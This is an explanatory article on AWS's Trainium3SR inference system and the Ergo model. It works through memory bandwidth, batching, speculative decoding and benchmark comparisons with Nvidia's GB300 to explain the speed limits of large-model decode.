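# AWS Trainium3SR and Amazon's entry into low-latency AI inference

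## What did Amazon announce in December 2026?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced Trainium3SR on 1 December 2026 at re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas. Trainium3SR is a computer system for running large, trained AI models at high speed to answer requests, a task called inference. It pairs Trainium3, the AI chip AWS released a year earlier, with a new chip built around static random-access memory (SRAM), a fast type of memory located on the processor itself.

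Most customers cannot use the system yet. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that AWS opened it in limited preview and promised more capacity over the next few months. Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, a model it released the same day. Amazon (2026) presents Ergo as a model for software engineering and agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its weights are open, so anyone can download the model and run it on other hardware.

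*Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, by Dolejš, is the source for most details of the announcement, including two speeds for Ergo. By Amazon's own figures, the model writes over 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second on Trainium3 alone and peaks at 2,200 on Trainium3SR. A page of English prose is perhaps 700 tokens, so the peak is about three pages per second. Dolejš describes the increase as nearly fivefold, but 2,200 is 5.5 times 400. His figure would fit a Trainium3 speed closer to 450. Amazon also says that models of similar ability usually run at less than half of Ergo's speed on Trainium3.

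The fast version of Ergo is called Turbo mode. Amazon has not published a price yet but will announce one later, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (2026). Dolejš reports that Amazon also plans to adapt other models, including partners' models, to Trainium3SR on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers rent access to AI models.

Amazon announced Trainium3SR alongside a good deal of other hardware, including new server types that run on its general-purpose Graviton5 processor and a new networking and security card, Nitro v7. The company's news brief, *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026), lists Trainium3SR and Ergo first among that day's biggest announcements.

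### One name for two things

Amazon uses the name Trainium3SR for both a chip and a system, sometimes within a few lines. The headline of the Chinese edition of its press release, PR Newswire's *亚马逊发布更快的AI推理芯片Trainium3SR，并公布Trainium、Graviton和Nitro系列新进展*, calls Trainium3SR a faster AI inference chip. The first key point below the headline describes it as a combination of Trainium3 and a new SRAM-based chip, which would make it a system. The next key point mentions Trainium3 and Trainium3SR side by side, and there the name can only mean the new chip.

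Reporters repeated the confusion over what "Trainium3SR" refers to. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, calls it an inference-focused chip and, one sentence later, a system that contains such a chip. Dotson first uses the name for the system but later says Ergo runs on "Trainium3 and Trainium3SR together", which seems to mean only the new chip. It is more useful to call the whole system Trainium3SR and the new part "the SRAM chip".

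Trainium3SR joins last year's Trainium3 accelerator, unchanged, to chips with a large amount of SRAM, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026). It is not a revised Trainium3, as its name might suggest. AWS's product page for the family lists Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, but not Trainium3SR. Trainium4 is a separate product and a full successor to Trainium3. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS expects the first Trainium4 machines to enter production in the second half of 2027.

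### From prompt to answer

Following one short request through a model helps show what the new chip is for. Suppose someone types "Which planet is the largest?" and Ergo replies "Jupiter is the largest planet."

Software first splits the request into tokens. It usually gives each common word and punctuation mark its own token and splits rarer words into two or more. In the simplest case, the request has six tokens (five words and a question mark), and the reply also has six.

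The tokens then pass through the model, which consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that hold what the model has learned. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In Ergo, each token passes through eight of 256 experts, plus one that every token shares. The weights used to process any one token, called the active parameters, number 55 billion, or 5 percent of the total.

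The first phase is prefill. All six tokens of the question are available from the start, so the model can process them together in a single pass. This takes a lot of arithmetic, especially when the request is a long document. The pass predicts the first token of the answer, "Jupiter". It also computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in each attention layer (the layers that relate tokens to one another). The model compares later tokens with the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant to them, then uses the matching values. The machine stores these lists in the KV (key-value) cache, which Dolejš describes as the model's working memory of the conversation. Without it, the model would have to recompute the lists for the whole conversation each time it added a token.

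The next phase, decode, writes the rest of the answer. The model takes "Jupiter" as its new input, runs it through the weights, reads the KV cache and predicts "is". It adds the keys and values for "Jupiter" to the cache, then takes "is" as the next input and predicts "the". This repeats until the model predicts a marker that ends the answer. In this basic form of decode, the passes cannot run in parallel because the model needs each token before it can work on the next. The model processed all six tokens of the question in one pass, but it needs a separate pass for each token of the answer.

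(Dotson's account has the model reading the conversation one token at a time during decode. The reading of the request is over by then; what comes one at a time is the writing.)

The processor has to fetch the weights from memory again for each of those passes, so Dolejš concludes that decode speed depends mainly on moving data. The article describes the chip as loading all of the model's weights for every token. That is correct for a model without experts, but Ergo uses only the active 5 percent of its weights for a single user's token, which is still tens of billions of numbers.

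The KV cache adds to the load as a conversation grows. Six tokens about planets add almost nothing, but a large code base may add a hundred thousand tokens or more, and the model has to look back over them for every token it writes. Ergo's design reduces this load a little. Xie and colleagues report three layers with sliding-window attention, which look back only over a recent stretch of text, for every layer that looks back over the whole text.

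### Two kinds of memory

Most high-end AI chips keep weights and KV cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed close enough to the processor for a very wide connection. Trainium3, a typical example, has 144 gigabytes of HBM and can read from it at 4.9 terabytes per second. If the model fits, this memory bandwidth tends to matter more for decode than capacity does.

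This is extremely fast by the standards of an ordinary computer. But according to Dolejš, Amazon argues that even HBM limits how quickly a model can generate tokens, and that SRAM on the processor removes most of the bottleneck. Dotson compares ordinary memory to walking down the street for the mail, and SRAM to a mailbox attached to the house. The comparison is fair, but the data still have to move, contrary to what Dotson writes. They travel much shorter distances, through many more connections at once. LeMagIT's headline describes the new memory as 58 times as fast, presumably compared with the HBM on Trainium3.

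SRAM is much faster than HBM, but it takes up too much space to use for everything. An SRAM cell normally needs six transistors to store one bit, while the memory in an HBM stack needs one transistor and a capacitor. SRAM also takes up area on the processor that could otherwise be used for arithmetic. A designer gets far less SRAM than HBM for the same money and area, and a model with 1.1 trillion weights needs a lot of memory.

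Amazon uses the new SRAM chip only for decode, the phase that gains most from its memory. Trainium3 still handles prefill, which involves heavy arithmetic. In the planet example, Trainium3 would read the question and the SRAM chip would write the sentence about Jupiter. Dolejš says the package also includes a high-speed scale-up network, meaning fast links that let many chips work on one model as a single machine, and one software development kit for the whole system. Amazon says owning all these parts allows optimizations that separate components would not.

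### Speed for one user, output for all

"Tokens per second" can refer to two quantities, and chip makers quote both. Output speed is the number of tokens one user receives each second. Throughput is the number a machine produces each second for all its users together.

A machine can have higher throughput than another but serve each user more slowly. Suppose one machine decodes for 100 people at once and gives each of them 50 tokens per second, for a throughput of 5,000 tokens per second. A second machine serves two people at 2,000 tokens per second each, for a throughput of 4,000. The second machine produces less in total, but its users get answers forty times as fast. A machine's batch is the group of requests it decodes at the same time. A large batch generally helps throughput, since one reading of the weights can serve many users.

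Amazon's earlier claims for its chips mostly emphasized throughput. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) says Trainium3 produces over five times as many output tokens per megawatt as Trainium2, "at similar latency per user".

The 2,200 tokens per second for Ergo is probably the output speed for a single user. Amazon compares Ergo's ordinary speed of 400 tokens per second with the speeds of comparable models, and that comparison would mean little if the figures were totals for machines with unknown numbers of users. Amazon did not give the throughput alongside the headline figure, so it is unclear how many people one system can serve at that speed, which will strongly affect the price.

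### What "low latency" means

SemiAnalysis saw the announcement as a change of direction. Its 4 December report has the line "Amazon Enters the Low Latency Arena with Trainium3SR" in its subtitle. Xie and colleagues count the system among the biggest surprises of the conference, though they had told their own subscribers about it in early October. They also call it the newest entrant into the "SRAM chip arena", so they see Amazon as joining existing competitors.

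Someone who sends a request to a model experiences two kinds of latency. The first is the delay before any answer appears, which covers prefill and any time in a queue. The second is the short gap between one token and the next. Xie and colleagues use "low latency" to describe decode, so they mean the second kind. At 400 tokens per second, a new token arrives every 2.5 milliseconds, and at 2,200, one arrives about every 0.45 milliseconds.

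Nobody would notice the difference for the sentence about Jupiter, because its six tokens take only 15 milliseconds even at the lower speed. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2.5 seconds to write at 400 tokens per second, and less than half a second at 2,200. But faster decode does not shorten the wait before the first token. If that wait is half a second on both systems, the full answer takes 3 seconds on the slower system and a little under 1 second on the faster one, so decoding 5.5 times as fast delivers the answer only about three times as soon. With a very long request and a short reply, the gain could almost disappear.

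## Why does the speed of an AI's answer depend on memory?

During decode, an AI chip spends most of its time fetching numbers and very little calculating with them. Manish AI's *The Specialist Chip* (2026), an essay on SRAM hardware, follows a token through one layer of a typical model. The processor multiplies the token's list of numbers by three matrices of weights to get a key, a value and a query, then compares the query with the keys in the KV cache. After this attention step, it multiplies the result by the larger matrices in the feed-forward part of the layer, which in Ergo consists of the experts. The next layer does the same with its own weights.

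An ordinary AI chip has far too little memory on the processor to hold tens of gigabytes of weights between tokens, so it has to read them all from HBM for every token.

### The bandwidth limit

To write one token for one user, the machine reads the active weights once and the user's KV cache once. Its memory can deliver only so many bytes per second. Dividing that bandwidth by the bytes needed per token gives the highest possible output speed:

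output speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of active weights + bytes of KV cache)

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses a version of this formula that leaves out the KV cache. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 GB. By the survey's calculation, no single chip with HBM can run it to generate more than a few tens of tokens per second for one user.

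Real machines fall short of the ceiling, and faster memory alone doesn't guarantee a proportional gain in speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single-user decode on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Nvidia's L4, a small and fairly slow chip, reached about 81 percent of its peak memory bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27 percent. The paper attributes the H100's gap to software overhead, because the host computer has to launch each small operation on the AI chip, and this takes up much of the time when the chip's memory is very fast. A model as large as Ergo has more data to read in each operation, so the overhead should matter less.

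### Why reading a prompt is different

Prefill and decode use the same weights, but during prefill the processor can apply each weight it fetches to many tokens. Engineers describe this difference with arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations a processor performs per byte it reads from memory.

Applying one weight to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If each weight takes up one byte (8 bits), decode for a single user has an arithmetic intensity of about 2 operations per byte. In a model without experts, processing a 1,000-token prompt raises this to about 2,000, because the processor reads each weight from memory once and uses it for all 1,000 tokens.

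Whether memory or arithmetic limits speed depends on the chip. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia research study of how fast decode can get, models a chip based on Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. The chip performs 2.25 quadrillion operations per second and reads 4 terabytes per second, so it can do about 560 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. At an intensity of 2 operations per byte, the chip uses well under 1 percent of its arithmetic capacity. At 2,000, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so faster memory would not help.

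*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates both speed limits for an older Nvidia chip, the A100, running a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each. The chip's arithmetic speed would allow more than 10,000 tokens per second, but its memory speed limits a single user to about 145.

A mixture-of-experts model needs a longer prompt before arithmetic becomes the limit. The tokens in a 1,000-token prompt go to different experts and together use nearly all of Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights, but each token needs arithmetic for only 55 billion. At 8 bits per weight, the intensity is about 100. On the chip that Davies and colleagues model, arithmetic would start to limit Ergo's prefill at around 5,600 tokens. Coding agents often send prompts longer than that, and an operator can also process several short prompts together.

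### The limit for Ergo

The formula gives a rough speed limit for Ergo on Trainium3. At 8 bits per weight, Ergo's 55 billion active parameters take up 55 GB. One Trainium3 reads 4.9 TB per second, so it could read them at most 89 times per second. The table repeats the calculation at 4 bits because Amazon distributes Ergo's weights in both formats. Both calculations ignore the KV cache and the fact that the full model is too large for one chip.

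| | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Data read per token | 55 GB | 27.5 GB |
| Ceiling on one Trainium3 | 89 tokens/s | 178 tokens/s |
| Bandwidth needed for 400 tokens/s | 22 TB/s | 11 TB/s |
| Bandwidth needed for 2,200 tokens/s | 121 TB/s | 60.5 TB/s |

The 4-bit column slightly overstates the maximum speed. TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory, lists the 4-bit version at 626 GB and the 16-bit version at 2.22 TB. That ratio implies the 4-bit version uses about 4.5 bits per weight, probably because the format stores extra scaling factors and keeps some weights at higher precision. If the active weights have the same average, the machine reads 31 GB per token and the ceiling on one chip is closer to 158 tokens per second.

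With 8-bit weights, Amazon's ordinary speed of 400 tokens per second needs the combined memory bandwidth of five Trainium3 chips, and 2,200 tokens per second needs the bandwidth of 25. The 8-bit version of Ergo is 1.17 TB, so it takes nine chips to hold it. Together, those nine chips could read the active weights about 800 times per second, which puts 400 tokens per second well within their limit.

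A long conversation lowers these ceilings. Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama-405B, an older Meta model without experts, needs 15.75 GB of KV cache for one user with 64,000 tokens of context. That is small next to Llama's 405 GB of 8-bit weights, but a cache that size would matter more for Ergo, which reads only 55 GB of weights per token. It would lower the ceiling on one Trainium3 from 89 tokens per second to 69. Ergo probably reads less cache than this because it has sliding-window layers.

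### Why more chips stop helping

Amazon can't simply use 25 Trainium3s to generate 2,200 tokens per second, even though they have enough memory bandwidth, because the chips have to exchange data.

An operator can spread a model over several chips in two main ways. The first is to give each chip a few complete layers and pass each token from chip to chip. This lets the machine serve more users, but no single user gets faster answers, because each token must still go through all the layers in order. To speed up one user's answer, the operator has to split every layer across the chips, so that they read their slices of the weights at the same time. Each chip then has only part of the result, and the chips must combine their parts before the model can continue.

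At 2,200 tokens per second, each token has to be produced in about 455 microseconds. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists several large open models from 2026 with 62 to 78 layers. The closest to Ergo in size, from the French company Mistral, has 72 layers and 1 trillion weights, 52 billion of them active. If Ergo also has 72 layers, the reading, the arithmetic and the messages for each layer have to fit in 6.3 microseconds. The limit would be 7.3 microseconds with 62 layers and 5.8 with 78.

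Davies and colleagues assume that the chips have to combine results three times per layer. They allow 1.5 microseconds each time for groups of more than 16 chips and 0.2 microseconds for smaller groups, based on some of the fastest links demonstrated. In a large group, combining results therefore takes 4.5 of the 6.3 microseconds available for each layer, or 324 microseconds per token over 72 layers. That leaves about 130 microseconds for everything else. Reading 55 GB in that time requires about 420 TB per second, three and a half times the 121 TB per second in the table.

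Adding chips shortens the time spent reading memory but not the time spent sending messages between chips, so each doubling helps less. On these assumptions, 32 Trainium3s could write at most about 1,480 tokens per second for one user, 64 could write 2,000 and 128 could write 2,430. The first doubling adds 35 percent and the second 21 percent. Even with infinitely fast memory, the limit would be only about 3,100 tokens per second. These figures depend heavily on the delay per message, and Amazon's links may be faster or slower than Davies and colleagues assume.

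The study's own results for Llama-405B are similar. With 4,000 tokens of context, 8 of the modeled chips reach 86 tokens per second, 32 reach 290 and 128 reach 776, so 16 times as many chips deliver 9 times the speed. Davies and colleagues find that doubling or quadrupling each chip's memory bandwidth also helps a great deal, but further increases help less and less unless the messages between chips get faster too. They conclude that hardware can reach 2,000 tokens per second per user fairly easily, while 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter contexts or ways to generate several tokens at once.

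Much faster memory on each chip helps because it shortens the time spent reading data from memory. It can also reduce the number of chips that have to exchange messages, as long as the model still fits on fewer chips.

### Sharing each reading among many users

When the machine serves only one person, almost all of its arithmetic capacity is idle. Operators normally avoid this by decoding in large batches, which raises arithmetic intensity and lowers the cost of each token.

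In a model without experts, adding the first extra users slows each user only slightly. Davies and colleagues calculate that for Llama-70B with a short context, slowing each user from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second lets the hardware produce almost 30 times as many tokens per watt. At the high-throughput extreme, 128 of their modeled chips can produce 822,000 tokens per second in total, but each user gets only 42.

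Batching works less well for Ergo, because different users' tokens need different experts. One token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. If each token picked its experts at random, a batch of B users would use on average this share of them:

1 − (1 − 8/256)^B

For eight users, that is 22 percent, or about 57 experts. Ergo's published sizes also imply that about 21 billion weights are common to all tokens and the other 1,079 billion belong to the 256 experts, if 55 billion of the 1.1 trillion weights are active when 8 experts are in use.

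The next table applies these numbers to a hypothetical machine that reads 121 TB per second, enough to give one user 2,200 tokens per second at 8 bits. The table leaves out the KV cache and the messages between chips.

| Users in the batch | Experts read per layer | Data read per pass | Output speed (tokens/s per user) | Throughput (tokens/s in total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 55 GB | 2,200 | 2,200 |
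| 8 | 57 | 263 GB | 460 | 3,700 |
| 32 | 163 | 709 GB | 171 | 5,500 |
| 128 | 252 | 1,081 GB | 112 | 14,300 |
| 512 | 256 | 1,100 GB | 110 | 56,300 |

The first few extra users slow everyone down sharply. With eight users, each gets about a fifth of the speed a single user would get, and the machine's total output rises by only two thirds. By 128 users, the machine is already reading nearly every expert, so going from 128 to 512 almost quadruples the output and slows each user by less than 2 percent. If the machine costs the same to run either way, a token for the single user costs about 25 times as much as a token in the batch of 512.

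Real models choose some experts more often than others rather than picking at random, so a real batch would read somewhat less than the table suggests. The middle rows would improve, but the general pattern would probably stay the same.

Davies and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that larger batches slow each user of a mixture-of-experts model only slightly. The difference seems to come from how much data they assume is read for a single user. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, their single-user figure is 52 tokens per second on eight chips with a combined bandwidth of 32 TB per second. That is about 615 GB per token, so their calculation appears to include reading nearly all the weights even for one user. Adding users then requires little extra reading, because most of the experts are already being read. Their conclusion fits the bottom rows of the table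 but not the top ones, where a very fast service would have to operate.

The KV cache also limits batching, because each user needs a separate cache, while all users share the same weights. For Llama-405B with 64,000 tokens of context, 32 users need 504 GB of cache, which is more than the model takes up at 8 bits. The machine has to hold the entire cache and read it on every pass. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) notes that throughput depends heavily on how many requests fit into a chip's high-bandwidth memory at once. The 512-user row is therefore too optimistic in practice, especially for long conversations.

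Ordinary services have enough time per token to process requests in large batches. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens per second, as a typical target for interactive use. Every row of the table is faster than that. At a target of 0.45 milliseconds per token, the imaginary machine can process only one request at a time.

### Getting several tokens from one pass

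Memory bandwidth limits the number of passes through the model per second. The same limit applies to tokens only if each pass produces one token, and speculative decoding can produce several per pass.

A small, fast model, or another method that needs little compute, first guesses the next few tokens. The full model can then check all the guesses in one pass because, as in prefill, the tokens are already available to process together. It keeps the guesses before the first wrong one, which it replaces with its own token. If every guess is right, the same pass also produces one more token. With a proper checking rule, this doesn't lower the quality of the answer, because the full model checks or generates every token.

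Suppose the cheap method guesses k tokens, and each guess has a probability α of being right if the ones before it were right. The pass always yields one token from the full model. It yields a second with probability α, a third with probability α², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore:

1 + α + α² + … + α^k = (1 − α^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

With four guesses and an 80 percent chance for each, this comes to 3.36 tokens per pass. If a checking pass took no longer than an ordinary one, Ergo's maximum speed on a single Trainium3 would rise from 89 to about 300 tokens per second.

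Ergo's experts also limit the speedup from guessing tokens ahead. Checking four guesses means processing five tokens at once. If the experts used for each token were independent of those used for the others, the machine would have to read about 180 GB instead of 55 GB. Each pass would take 3.3 times as long and yield 3.36 times as many tokens, so generation would be barely faster. Neighboring tokens probably share some experts, so the maximum speed is between 92 and 300 tokens per second, before accounting for the time spent guessing.

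Speculative decoding helps more when messages between chips take up most of the time, because one round of messages can serve all five tokens. At 3.36 tokens per pass, an output speed of 2,200 tokens per second requires only about 655 passes per second, which allows 1,528 microseconds per pass instead of 455. If the messages still take 324 microseconds, about 1,200 remain for reading from memory. The bandwidth needed then falls from about 420 TB per second to between 46 and 149, depending on how many experts the tokens share.

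Speculative decoding is common in current models. Raschka's gallery includes a Tencent model with 770 billion weights that comes with its own guessing model of 3.3 billion, and a MiniMax model with a built-in component for the same purpose. Developers can also add it to existing models. The blog of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, describes how the companies Inferact and Red Hat did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Spark Open.

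The speed therefore depends on what the model is writing. Repetitive code is easier to guess than unusual prose. If a machine reaches 2,200 tokens per second when 80 percent of the guesses are right, it would reach only about 1,270 at 50 percent, where the average pass yields 1.94 tokens.

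## What can the standard Trainium3 do on its own?

Trainium3's main strength is its low cost. In a November 2026 benchmark, it processed about twice as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, at speeds of up to about 350 tokens per second per user. That is fast for an ordinary AI service, but less than a sixth of the peak speed Amazon gives for Trainium3SR.

### Arithmetic and memory

Amazon made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025. It was AWS's first chip from a 3-nanometer manufacturing process. Customers rent it as part of an UltraServer, a machine with up to 144 of the chips. Amazon puts the largest UltraServer at 362 petaflops, or 362 quadrillion operations per second, on 8-bit numbers (FP8). Dividing by 144 gives 2.51 petaflops per chip, which agrees with the 2,517 teraflops in AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. The same document compares the chip with its predecessor:

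| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,299 teraflops | 2,517 teraflops |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 667 teraflops | 671 teraflops |
| HBM capacity | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Main on-chip SRAM | 224 MB | 256 MB |
| Links to other chips | 1.28 TB/s | 2.56 TB/s |

Trainium3 can perform about 514 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM, up from 448 on Trainium2. Decode for a single user uses only about 2 operations per byte, so it benefits from Trainium3's extra bandwidth but not its extra compute.

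That bandwidth comes from four stacks of HBM3E, a recent version of HBM, each with 1,024 data connections. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, put the speed of each connection at 9.6 gigabits per second, the highest they had seen for this type of memory. The total is 4 × 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8, or about 4,915 gigabytes per second (4.9 TB/s). AWS's programming manual, the *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, gives a slightly lower figure of 4.7 TB/s, which would reduce the chip's decode limits by 4 percent.

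Trainium3 does arithmetic on 4-bit numbers no faster than on 8-bit numbers, unlike recent Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues argue that this matters little for decode. An operator can store the weights at 4 bits and have the chip convert them to 8 bits after reading them, which still halves the data the chip has to fetch.

### The engines inside each core

Each chip has eight cores, and each core has four types of processing unit, which AWS calls engines. To run one layer of a model, the chip copies a block of weights from HBM into the core's SRAM. The tensor engine then does the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work.

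The tensor engine is a grid of 128 by 128 small processing elements. A program loads one set of numbers into the grid, where they stay, and streams a second set across it. With 8-bit numbers, each element performs four multiplications and four additions per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 2.4 billion cycles per second:

128 × 128 × 8 × 2.4 billion ≈ 315 trillion operations per second

The chip's eight cores together provide 2,517 teraflops. After the program loads weights into the grid, the grid can apply them to thousands of tokens during prefill. During decode for one user, it applies them to only one token and then has to wait for more weights.

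The other engines handle the steps between multiplications:

- The vector engine computes results that depend on many numbers at once. In attention, for example, it turns the scores for all earlier tokens into shares that add up to 1. This step needs a great many exponentials, and Trainium3 has a new instruction that computes them four times as fast as the older method. Patel and colleagues explain that slow exponentials would leave the tensor engine waiting.
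- The scalar engine applies the same operation to each number separately. Ergo's experts use a simple one, according to Xie and colleagues: it replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest.
- The general-purpose engine, GpSimd, runs ordinary C++ code, for operations that don't suit the other three.

Trainium3 already has SRAM, but only as working space. Its 256 MB can hold about half a percent of the 55 GB of 8-bit weights that Ergo needs for each token. Keeping even the 4-bit version of Ergo entirely in SRAM would take more than 2,300 chips. Tom's Hardware notes that the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip, controls what goes into this memory. On many other processors, the hardware controls this as the program runs.

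The chip seems to use its HBM efficiently. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) measured individual parts of Trainium3 and found that the chip can reach peak memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces, which the paper says Nvidia's GPUs can't do. This is promising for decode, although a whole model may not run as efficiently as a test of one operation.

### The network

Ergo is too large for one Trainium3, so its speed also depends on how quickly the chips exchange data. Trainium2 machines link each chip directly to its neighbors in a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around. This works well for models without experts, but in a mixture-of-experts model, a token's experts may be on any of the chips, so many chips need to send data to many others at once. Patel and colleagues report that the torus runs short of bandwidth when this traffic grows.

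Amazon therefore added switches to the main versions of Trainium3. The air-cooled version joins 64 chips and the liquid-cooled version joins 144, each across two racks. Patel and colleagues expected most of the Trainium3 chips Amazon deployed in 2026 to go into the smaller version, because many data centers can't yet cool the larger one.

The smaller version's 64 chips have 9.2 TB of HBM, nearly eight times the size of Ergo at 8 bits. Patel and colleagues estimate that 64 chips are enough to decode mixture-of-experts models with 2 to 3 trillion weights, and that the larger version becomes clearly useful above 4 trillion. The larger version does little for prefill, which depends mostly on arithmetic.

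Amazon started with switches that had too few ports to connect every chip in a rack directly. In the 64-chip version, a message may need two hops to reach another chip in the same rack and three to reach the other rack. In the 144-chip version, it may need three hops within a rack and four between racks. Amazon planned to install larger switches later, which would let any two chips in the same rack of the 64-chip version communicate in one hop.

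AWS claims that the extra hops add little delay. Trainium3 chips forward messages automatically and can send data directly from one chip's SRAM to another's. Patel and colleagues accept the claim when they compare Trainium3 with Nvidia's GPUs, whose transfers have to start or end in the slower HBM.

The 2.56 TB/s that AWS lists for each chip's links counts both directions and includes spare lanes. Each chip has 160 lanes and keeps 16 in reserve in case others fail. Each lane carries 8 GB/s each way, so the remaining 144 provide 1.15 TB/s in each direction. AWS could have used the spare lanes for extra bandwidth, but Patel and colleagues explain that this would not speed up decode, where messages are small and delay matters more than bandwidth.

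### Trainium3 against Nvidia's GB300

The best outside evidence on Trainium3's speed comes from AgentX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark for coding agents. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the firm recorded and anonymized 393 of its own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The benchmark replays the requests on their original schedule and varies the number of sessions running at once, which trades output speed against throughput.

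*Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request has about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. Most of that input repeats earlier parts of the session and is already in the KV cache, so the machine doesn't have to process it again. But in about 44 percent of the sessions the main agent starts helper agents, and their new requests cause bursts of prefill.

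Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November 2026. The model was GLM-5.2/5.3, a 744-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran at 4 bits per weight on vLLM. Faisal describes the 144-chip UltraServer, but Chen and colleagues call the machine "Trainium 3 PDS", the codename of the air-cooled version with 64 chips.

The table compares Trainium3 with the GB300 at four output speeds, each of which about 90 percent of users reach or exceed. The last column divides the advantage per dollar by 2.2, the ratio of SemiAnalysis's hourly cost estimates for the two chips ($2.31 for a GB300 and $1.05 for a Trainium3).

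| Output speed (tokens/s per user) | Trainium3's tokens per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Trainium3's tokens per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from the chip's lower cost. The two perform about equally per chip, which is still a good result for Trainium3 because the GB300 has twice as much HBM. The headline of EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) probably refers to this per-chip comparison, since 4 percent matches Trainium3's lead per chip at 250 tokens per second.

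Before Trainium3 joined the benchmark, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* listed the GB300 at $0.12 per million tokens when each user gets 255 tokens per second. If that figure still held in November, Trainium3 would cost about $0.05 per million. These token counts almost certainly include input tokens, most of which cost little because they come from the cache, so an output token must cost far more than these averages. SemiAnalysis also lists a GB300 chip at 17,187 tokens per second when each user gets 130. If those were all output tokens, one chip would be generating text for 132 users at once, many of them with very long conversations.

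Trainium3 takes longer than the GB300 to start answering. EconoTimes reports that at peak performance, 90 percent of requests got their first token within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and within 1.8 seconds on the GB300. Quilici and colleagues consider 0.2 to 5 seconds normal for agents, so 4.5 seconds is near the upper end.

This delay matters for Trainium3SR because Trainium3 still does its prefill. At 250 tokens per second, a reply of 444 tokens takes 1.8 seconds to write, so a user who waits 4.5 seconds for the first token gets the full reply after 6.3 seconds. Speeding up decode to 2,200 tokens per second would cut that total only to 4.7 seconds. Most requests have a first-token wait shorter than 4.5 seconds, so faster decode would cut their total time by a larger percentage.

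The comparison has several weaknesses. SemiAnalysis calls the Trainium3 results an "official preview" that may still change. Its cost estimates are for a large company that owns the chips, so AWS customers who rent them will see different prices. AgentX tests long coding sessions, and the published comparison covers only one model, which is not Ergo. Part of the article by Chen and colleagues is behind a paywall.

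Nvidia's best system is now Vera Rubin, which is newer than the GB300. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 beat every other accelerator in the benchmark except Vera Rubin on performance per dollar. According to Faisal, Nvidia's own figures give Vera Rubin 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3.

### Users and software

Anthropic is the best-known outside user. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs its models for customers on both Trainium2 and Trainium3, and also uses the chips to generate text for reinforcement learning. Amazon uses Trainium3 for Bedrock, and was already serving Bedrock customers on it when the chip became generally available.

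Anthropic and Bedrock both rely on software that other customers don't have. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had built its own inference engine and hand-written its kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip. Bedrock used a private version of vLLM. Most other customers depend on Neuron, AWS's standard software for Trainium.

Chen and Patel tried Neuron on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks in the fall of 2026, mainly for training, and liked it. Neuron now works directly with PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models. With earlier versions, they had to relearn how to write a training program. In theory, most PyTorch code written for Nvidia chips now needs only one change, from "cuda" to "neuron". Chen and Patel also consider Neuron's profiler, which shows where a program loses time, much better than Nvidia's or AMD's. But they ran into a couple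 of bugs, and they call Neuron "nowhere close" to the maturity of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

There is less evidence about inference for ordinary customers. The AgentX results are encouraging because they came from vLLM, which anyone can use, rather than Anthropic's private engine. But Amazon submitted them, and its engineers know the chip better than any customer does.

### The remaining gap in speed

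Faisal reports a top Trainium3 speed of about 350 tokens per second per user, for GLM. Amazon's figure for Ergo is a little over 400. These are reasonably close, given that they come from different models and probably from requests of different lengths.

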